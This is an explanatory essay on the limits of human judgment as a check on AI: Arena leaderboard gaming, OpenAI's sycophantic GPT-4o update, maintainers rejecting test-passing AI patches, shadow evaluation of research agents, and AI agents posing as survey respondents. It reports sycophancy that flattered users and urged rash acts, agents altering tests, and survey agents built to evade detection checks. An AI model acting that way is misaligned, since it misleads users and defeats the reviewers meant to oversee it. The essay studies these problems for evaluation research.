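To test how much Arena data might help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of that data in the training mixture. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English questions from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

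| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study's much-quoted figure of 112% is the relative increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. It is not a 112% rise in an Arena score, and no human voted in the experiment. LMArena makes the same objection. ArenaHard's ranking of models correlates at 98.6% with LMArena's, so some of the gain would probably carry over to human votes, but a correlation across existing models can't show how much.

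Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena. This is fairly weak evidence, because training on conversations probably wouldn't teach a model much law or chemistry anyway. A more informative test would have been to have people who don't use the Arena ask their own questions and judge the answers.

### Length, lists and Llama 4

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard, which few people expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reports that in some of its battles against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini favoured lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the organisers controlled for length and formatting.

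A control of this kind adds a term to the rating model. For length alone, it would be

log odds that i beats j = ln θᵢ − ln θⱼ + γ × (difference in length),

where γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. If two models are equally good but the one with longer answers wins 60% of the votes, its length is worth 70 points. That is more than five times the average luck in choosing the best of 27 variants. More votes don't reduce it either, because it is an error that voters share.

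The organisers later noticed that new models seemed more emotionally expressive, so Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and sentiment to the style control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They acknowledge that they only observed votes and ran no experiment. If cheerful answers also tend to be better, the control will remove some real quality along with the style. It also can't correct for a feature that nobody has thought to measure, and choosing the highest-scoring of many model variants could favour such a feature.

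Meta's Llama 4 shows how far a developer can adapt a model to these voters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. Within days, LMArena said the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

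LMArena then tested the downloadable version. It ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that the differences between models' scores are often marginal. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models then tracked on an index that combines many benchmarks. The released model was respectable, but the advertised score belonged to a different version, which Meta had labelled experimental. As with Volkswagen's cars, customers got something that behaved differently from what the testers had measured.

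### The rules in 2026

The organisers have since changed some of their rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026, a developer who previews a model openly on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it. When a developer releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

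Arena hasn't adopted Singh and colleagues' two most important proposals, which were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants can be tested at once, for example to three. Developers can still test several variants anonymously, get the results privately and withdraw a model before release. Arena also still gives them conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave much the same rules on these points in April 2026.

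Waiting for fresh votes is a good way to correct for luck, but it doesn't help when a variant won because visitors like its style, since later visitors will probably like that style too.

### Voters who became harder to please

Human judgment can also change when nobody is gaming it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between fixed versions of models, so the models couldn't have improved or declined. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

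Changes in who was voting don't fully explain this, because the same voters also became harsher, though the researchers could follow them only by network address, which several people may share. Harder questions could also be a cause, but the rise remained when Chen and colleagues allowed for the questions' language and difficulty. They had no access to the text of the questions, so they may have missed some changes.

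Comparisons between models were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The drift in absolute verdicts was similar across models, which makes it possible to correct. Estimating each month's harshness from other models' battles and subtracting it reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that tracks satisfaction over time could make the same correction by keeping an old, unchanged model in every round.

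Retiring models can also distort the rankings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the organisers listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on an older mix of questions, and that mix changed over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and changing tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

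### The evidence for releasing the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

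OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the exact contribution of the thumbs data is uncertain.

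Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

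The doubts came from experts at OpenAI who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

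### Why the testers' unease was informative

Real users rated the update in the A/B test after training, but their ratings were a poor check on this fault. People who enjoy being agreed with will approve of a flattering model, and the thumbs data had already trained GPT-4o to please people like them. The result would have been good whether the update made answers more useful or only more agreeable. A thumbs-up also records how an answer feels at the time, and someone encouraged to make a rash decision may not regret it until weeks later.

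The testers applied a different standard. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. They had also used earlier models enough to notice a change. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training had rewarded this version for pleasing them. They were only partly independent, though, since they were model designers and their tastes had presumably influenced earlier versions.

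Arena voters and GPT-4o's testers were all human judges, but developers had optimised much more for the voters' approval than for the testers'. They had used it to choose between model variants, and Meta had customised a model for it. OpenAI had also optimised for its users' approval by making thumbs ratings part of the reward. The testers' impressions were therefore the only human judgment in the launch decision that nobody had optimised for.

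The weight those impressions deserved depends on how often testers are uneasy about a sound update. Suppose that one update in five has a serious fault, and that an A/B test is equally likely to favour faulty and sound updates. A good A/B result then leaves the chance of a fault at 20%. If testers are uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease raises the chance of a fault to 43%. If they are instead uneasy about half of the sound ones, the chance rises only to 23%.

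A 43% chance of a serious fault would easily justify a short delay. If the chance were 23%, the unease would add almost nothing to what OpenAI knew before anyone voiced it.

### How often is unease a false alarm?

We can't estimate the testers' false-alarm rate from one warning that came true. OpenAI didn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, or how many testers were happy with this one. It wrote its account because the launch had failed, and a company has much less reason to publish an unfounded worry. The testers' complaint that the model felt "slightly off" was also vague enough that it would have seemed just as perceptive if the update had proved too curt instead of too flattering.

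A few more cases would not show whether the testers are reliable. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Even if testers had raised no alarm about five sound updates in a row, testers with a 45% false alarm rate would produce that record by luck about one time in twenty. Chiang and colleagues' finding that experts and Arena voters usually agree doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show who is right when they disagree.

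A company could collect better data by asking each tester, before every launch, to write down how likely a serious fault is and what it might be. It would have to keep all of these forecasts, whatever the outcome, and compare them with what users later reported. Updates it held back would leave gaps, since nobody would find out whether the testers' worries were justified. Releasing some of those updates to a small group of informed volunteers would partly fill the gaps.

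### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. Most importantly for the testers, it committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, including those based on qualitative impressions, even when the A/B results look good.

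Letting the testers stop a launch is a sensible response to the mistake, but it gives teams a reason to work on satisfying them. Before April 2025 the testers' unease could be overruled, so teams had little reason to do this. Now a team whose update is rejected will revise and resubmit it until the testers stop objecting, much as a developer on the Arena tries one variant after another. Teams can learn little about the testers' tastes from a few verdicts a year, so the harm should be small at first. It would grow quickly if the company trained a reward model to predict those verdicts.

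OpenAI could protect itself by keeping a few testers out of the launch decision and recording their impressions only for later comparison. But one of them might notice the next serious fault, and the company would then have to ignore the warning or end the experiment.

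## AI-written code and research judged by maintainers and authors

Open-source software projects routinely rely on the kind of expert judgment that OpenAI overruled in April 2025. A programmer who wants to change a project submits the proposed changes as a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers decides whether to merge them into the code. Maintainers have reason to be careful, because they will have to repair and extend whatever they accept. Most benchmarks for AI coding agents omit this review and only run automated tests. Researchers can restore it by showing maintainers code that has already passed those tests.

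### Working code that nobody could merge

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, first tried this on a small scale. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. METR then ran tests that the agent had never seen, which the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent's code passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts.

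METR's staff read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged whether it could go into the project without substantial extra work. None could, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
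| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other faults, such as wordy or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that splits text without breaking up an emoji. Its function worked as well as the human version, but its tests and documentation were inadequate and the code broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems, and an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four attempts that passed.

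Four passing attempts are very few. Even if half of all passing attempts were good enough to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four were. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code, and they didn't maintain either project.

### Blind review by maintainers

METR (2026) fixed most of these problems in a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past issues from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

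METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. It asked them to review as they normally would but overlook missing tests, though they couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. They knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less suspicious of bugs.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the best result anyone could expect from such a review, and divides each model's merge rate by it. A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

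After this adjustment, the models' merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and 23% also passed review. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The adjustment accounts for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for bad patches that they accept. If maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, a 39% acceptance rate means that 57% of the passing AI patches were good. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, only 50% were good. The 68% is based on 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, but AI patches would still do worse across that range.

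METR points out that comparing AI patches with human ones is also unfair because human developers had usually revised their patches after reviewers' comments, whereas each model got a single attempt. The study therefore measures how much passing the tests overstates the value of a first draft, and a model that could respond to comments might do much better. Some maintainers may also have recognised a patch that their project had already merged.

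### Whether the gap grew

Test pass rates rose faster than merge rates from the older models to the newer ones. METR's main estimate is that the gap widened by 9.6 points a year, but the figure depends heavily on which models and projects it includes.

| Patches included | Average gap (points) | Change in the gap per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All five, without the adjustment | 34.9 | +15.5 (4.6) |
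| Only models that led the field when released | 20.6 | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | +23.7 (10.5) |

The gap itself appears in every row, but its growth doesn't. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak.

The gap could also widen without the tests becoming less informative. Suppose that, after the adjustment, 57% of passing patches were acceptable for every model. The oldest model passed the tests on about 32% of the issues and the newest on 66%, so the gap would have grown from 14 points to 29 only because more patches passed. That is about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR's main estimate. The data are therefore consistent with a pass meaning about as much in September 2025 as it had in mid-2024.

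*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about METR's results, goes further and argues that models' programming didn't improve for over a year. The study is too small to support this. With 95 issues per model, the difference between two models' merge rates has a standard error of about six points, so the study could easily miss a real improvement of ten points. METR also found that maintainers had fewer complaints about code quality with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Claude Opus 4. The post is right, though, that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models, and by October 2026 the newest model in the study was a year old.

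### Lost information or missing coverage

Maintainers might reject code that passes its tests for two reasons. The first is lost information: models may have learned to game the tests, so a pass means less than it used to. The second is missing coverage: the tests may never have checked some of the things maintainers want, such as documentation, so a pass was never direct evidence of them. Fresh tests of the same kind might help with lost information, but missing coverage requires tests that check those things.

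The 2025 study mostly points to gaps in test coverage. The agent couldn't tailor its code to the tests because it had never seen them, which METR checked. METR also excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. Poor documentation and formatting were about as common in passing attempts as in failing ones, which suggests that the tests barely measured either. This isn't surprising, because developers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, as OpenAI notes, not as a general standard for solving the task.

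In the larger study, maintainers rejected some patches for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests didn't cover. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the problem, which good tests should have caught. Maintainers reported more faults in core functionality for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though all these patches had passed the tests. That could be a sign of gaming the tests, but maintainers also reviewed more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (51, compared with 30). With Claude Opus 4, more of the problems were only about code quality.

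Leaked solutions, a known weakness of programming benchmarks, probably don't explain the gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts. A model that had memorised the human patch would tend to satisfy the maintainer as well as the tests, so leaks would inflate both results. Maintainers' verdicts on old public issues may therefore also be too favourable.

The two explanations can also work together. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that automated tests can score, and METR suggests that this could leave models weaker at everything the tests ignore. Suppose a set of tests doesn't check documentation, but 80% of the human patches that pass are well documented because careful programmers tend to do both jobs well. If a model trained only on test results documents 25% of its passing patches, passing the tests is a much weaker sign of good documentation for the model's patches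 than for human ones.

Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If information was lost | If coverage was missing |
|---|---|---|
| New tests of the same behaviour | Models do worse on them than on the old tests | Models do equally well on both |
| Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing code | It doesn't really work | It works but is hard to maintain |
| Two copies of a model with the same pass rate, only one of them trained on test results | Maintainers accept less of the test-trained copy's code | Maintainers accept both copies' code equally often |

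Comparing two copies would be the most convincing because only the optimisation pressure would change, but METR did not attempt this in either of its studies. New tests require fewer resources, but the 1991 school study suggests that they would have to differ in style as well as content.

The tests are still useful. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed them, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. These patches weren't a random sample, but if about 4% of all failing patches are acceptable, a pass doubles the odds that a maintainer would accept a patch and a fail cuts them to about an eighth. Developers can safely use the tests to reject bad code, but someone still needs to review the patches that pass.

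### Research questions with unpublished answers

Automated tests are even less help with research, because no program can check whether a paper answers an open question well. Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. An acceptance proves little if a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If each of twenty papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one will be accepted 88% of the time.

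In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative called shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For one, the agent had to find out whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. For the other, it had to devise an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

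For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing for experiments and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personality traits had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals for its alarm without success and concluded that no such signal existed, which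 the reviewer called a "huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Research questions whose authors have an answer but haven't published it make a strong held-out test. The agents couldn't have found the answers online or learned them in training, and no developer had trained a model to please these judges. The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell convincing experiments from unconvincing shortcuts. A conference reviewer with only a few hours might have missed the most important faults.

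The researchers had told the agents that reviewers would use the NeurIPS criteria, and the agents also got practice reviews from several AI tools. In about fifteen rounds, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

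A reviewer that rejects everything would have matched the AI reviewer's seemingly accurate record. The same is true of the authors, because the study had no human-written control like METR's 47 human patches. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, some of whose leaders are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and published the authors' reviews. A good control would be to have another team of people answer the same question, then give the authors both papers without saying which one an AI wrote.

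Two papers are also a very small sample. Before the experiment, the researchers' collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and an agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row about half the time. The very low scores make the result more convincing than two rejections alone would be, and GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it tried the second question in different agent software. But the study can't establish a success rate for AI research in general, and agents might do better on questions that need less originality.

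### How far experts agree

A single expert's verdict may depend heavily on which expert gives it. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much.

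The maintainers in METR's study also rejected 32% of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Their objections were mostly about finishing touches, and on average they judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable. When METR repeated its analysis counting any patch at least 80% of the way there as a success, the AI patches' adjusted scores were still only about half as high as their test scores. METR split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers with no overlap, so its study can't show how often two maintainers agree today.

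This kind of disagreement makes individual verdicts unreliable, but it can't explain why blinded maintainers accepted fewer AI patches than human ones, because random harshness should affect both kinds of patch equally.

A maintainer's taste is hard to separate from the quality of the code. In one task, a model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but this was a failure under the maintainer's standard because the function and direct printing might behave differently after a future change. That standard would seem fussy to someone who only wanted the program to work today, but probably not to someone who expected to maintain it for ten years.

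Reviewers also judge code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, human and AI revisions that had passed the same automatic checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI revision lower and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. Experienced reviewers did not clearly differ from the rest.

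This might be prejudice or a sensible response to the faults that METR's maintainers found when they didn't know who had written the code. We can't tell which from a survey about hypothetical revisions. METR's blinding reduced the problem, although a maintainer could sometimes have guessed the author from the code's style. Shadow evaluation has no such protection, and the authors would probably recognise an AI's paper on their own question even if nobody told them.

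### When merge decisions become training data

Expert review is slow and expensive, so AI developers have a reason to train a model to predict it. Public projects already have records of which pull requests their maintainers merged. Developers could reward a model for writing code like the code maintainers accepted, much as OpenAI rewarded summaries that people preferred.

Records of which pull requests were merged are a poor substitute for the careful review in METR's study. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that characteristics of the submitter were the strongest predictors of whether a pull request was merged. People and agents who submit AI-written pull requests are also much more likely to merge their own work, and those merges aren't independent judgments. Rejections can be just as hard to interpret. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain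 Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 attempted fixes and linked failure to merge to workflow and timing as well as bad code.

Merged code may also lack the evidence a careful reviewer would want. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), agents changed tests in more than a third of their attempts to make software faster, but only one attempt in nine included a test of speed. When merged fixes included tests, the old, slow code usually passed them too. Including a test also made no detectable difference to whether maintainers merged the fix, so training a model on these decisions would do little to encourage tests that work.

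Maintainers can instead write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that takes this approach, built by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They decided which faults would block a merge and which would only lower the score. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code and requires them to fail, which catches the empty tests that reviewers had let through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the 100 hardest.

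This improves coverage, but it also turns the maintainers' judgment into a reusable score that developers can optimise. As a precaution, Lu and colleagues had each task's writers try to get a good mark with deliberately bad code, and Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* adds that runs get zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. But Cognition invites all model developers to use the benchmark, and they can learn something about it from each result. A language model also grades the softer qualities, such as readability, so models may learn to please that grader rather than maintainers.

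No study in this group trained a model on maintainers' decisions and then showed its code to maintainers who were not involved in the training. The closest evidence comes from *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), in which coding agents evolved together with the AI reviewers that judged their patches. The system replaced its code reviewer three times, and each new reviewer used a narrower definition of failure. Only the reviewer that scored highest against known correct answers accepted working patches more often than broken ones, and it could not have been identified without those answers.

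Training on merge decisions would probably improve AI code at first, since models would learn to write documentation and follow conventions. Later, the easiest remaining way to raise the acceptance rate may be to write code whose faults reviewers don't notice, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did. Maintainers may also relax or tighten their standards as they see more AI-written code, as METR warns. A project could check for both by recording what happened to each patch after it was merged, such as whether someone had to remove or repair it within a year. It would have to keep those records out of training too.

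## Human raters who use AI or share its errors

METR's maintainers and the authors in the shadow evaluation were known experts judging work in their own field. Most human judgment costs less and comes from strangers. Researchers and AI developers recruit people through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where workers earn small sums for short tasks. A worker who asks a chatbot for the answer earns the same money with less effort. The buyer then believes a person has checked the AI system, when the answer came from an AI, possibly the same one.

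### How often paid workers use AI

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early measurement of AI use among crowd workers, reported in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, paying 44 MTurk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts. They then trained a classifier to distinguish summaries of the same abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT existed from ones they generated with ChatGPT. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written at the ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one.

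The researchers also logged keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared least with the original abstract, it labelled ten as AI-written. The classifier therefore seems sound, but the sample was only 46 summaries, and the confidence intervals for the two thresholds together run from 20% to 61%.

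These figures are weak evidence about other tasks. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 of their submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and the share didn't rise over that period. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

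The 1% may be too low, because three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. But it may be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the group used ChatGPT weekly. Neither study gives a separate figure for people paid to rate AI answers. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid tasks, so AI use in careful rating work could well be above average.

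AI use depends at least as much on the platform as on the task. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and MTurk. They suspected 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 MTurk participants of using AI, based on what people pasted and what they admitted.

### Agents that take the survey alone

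A worker can also have an AI do the whole task. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini that reads each page of a survey, answers in the character of an invented person, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible pauses and spelling mistakes. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless respondents. Completing tasks too hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, would have exposed it as an AI, and it declined 98% of them.

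Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased fake respondents would have changed which candidate led in national polls of about 1,600 people just before the 2024 US election. The agent correctly guessed the purpose of two political experiments at least 84% of the time, so it could in principle give researchers the result they hoped for.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a fake account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is good, and later measurements mostly support it.

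Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on people they had met in person and on AI agents, and kept the five that best separated the two groups. Some of the discarded tests flagged more than 16% of the real people. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the remaining five tests, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on MTurk. Five other platforms fell in between.

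A failed test doesn't prove that an AI agent gave the answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study, funded by Prolific, whose detector flagged under 1% of responses from 12 companies and about 16% from MTurk. The flagged answers were much worse than the ones chatbots gave to the same survey, so the researchers suspect they came from old-fashioned scripts, which don't give the buyer human judgment either.

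Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that would escape detection. The six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents were caught every time. One designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, and the tests he tried to evade never caught his agent. This shows fairly directly why designers should not be able to anticipate a check, though the evidence comes from only seven agents.

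The undetected agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid participants $1, but that deterrent may not last. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on a single computer, where each survey cost only electricity. All nine of their agents failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. The agents' written answers gave them away more clearly than their ratings or timing did. The researchers hadn't tuned any of the agents to evade the checks, and a cheap agent that also escapes detection has yet to be demonstrated.

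### What the countermeasures achieved

Researchers have tried asking workers not to use AI and making AI harder to use. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to different combinations of these two measures, again with medical abstracts, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Xu and Malkin tried each measure separately.

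| Measure | Estimated AI use without it | With it | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request (Veselovsky and colleagues) | 28% | 24% | Human summaries kept fewer key terms |
| Pasting disabled (Veselovsky and colleagues) | 28% | 24% | Pasting can no longer reveal AI use |
| Both (Veselovsky and colleagues) | 28% | 16% | Both of the above |
| Direct request (Xu and Malkin, Prolific) | 8% | 0% | – |
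| Pasting disabled (Xu and Malkin, MTurk) | 84% | At least 28% | 29% of responses were useless |

The fourth row compares four people out of 50 with none out of 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the last row, the two estimates use different methods because the researchers could no longer count pastes. Some workers on MTurk apparently altered the page's code to get around the block, and others answered a question about data policy with phrases like "traffic jam".

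Asking people afterwards whether they used AI doesn't work well either. Veselovsky and colleagues found near-certain signs of AI use, such as text from ChatGPT's web page, in the work of 31 workers, 11 of whom admitted it. Workers have little to lose by denying it. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, all 60 AI-assisted submissions that broke an explicit ban and had a payment decision earned the usual payment.

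Screening workers looks more promising than screening answers, because a few people made most of the assisted submissions. Without the 21 heaviest AI users, the share of assisted submissions would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. But a platform would have to identify those people in advance. Prolific's detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended questions, and about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers.

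### What a human answer adds

A rater's judgment adds information only to the extent that it differs from what the training signal already predicts, and only if the difference reflects the target property. Even a rater who never uses a chatbot can therefore add no information. Suppose a developer has a reward model's score for each answer and also buys a human rating. She learns nothing new if she could have predicted the rating from the score, or if the two differ only because the rater was tired or guessed.

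For example, suppose the score and the rating each equal the property, which has variance 1, plus an error with variance 1. Either one alone has a squared correlation of 0.50 with the property. Averaging the two leaves this at 0.50 if their errors are identical, and raises it to 0.57 if the errors correlate at 0.5 and to 0.67 if they are independent. The rater is equally accurate in all three cases, so her value to the developer depends on whether she makes different mistakes from the reward model.

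The same reasoning applies to raters among themselves. If each of n raters has an error of variance σ², and any two errors correlate at r, the error of their average has the variance

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With m independent raters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the panel is worth:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies this formula to people's preferences between AI answers. As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

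| Correlation between errors | 10 raters count as | 100 raters count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If raters' errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.3, a hundred raters give about as much information as three whose errors are independent. Twenty-one raters are already equivalent to exactly three, and adding more never brings the total to four. Agreement between raters doesn't measure r, because good raters also agree when they are all right, so measuring r requires some questions with known answers.

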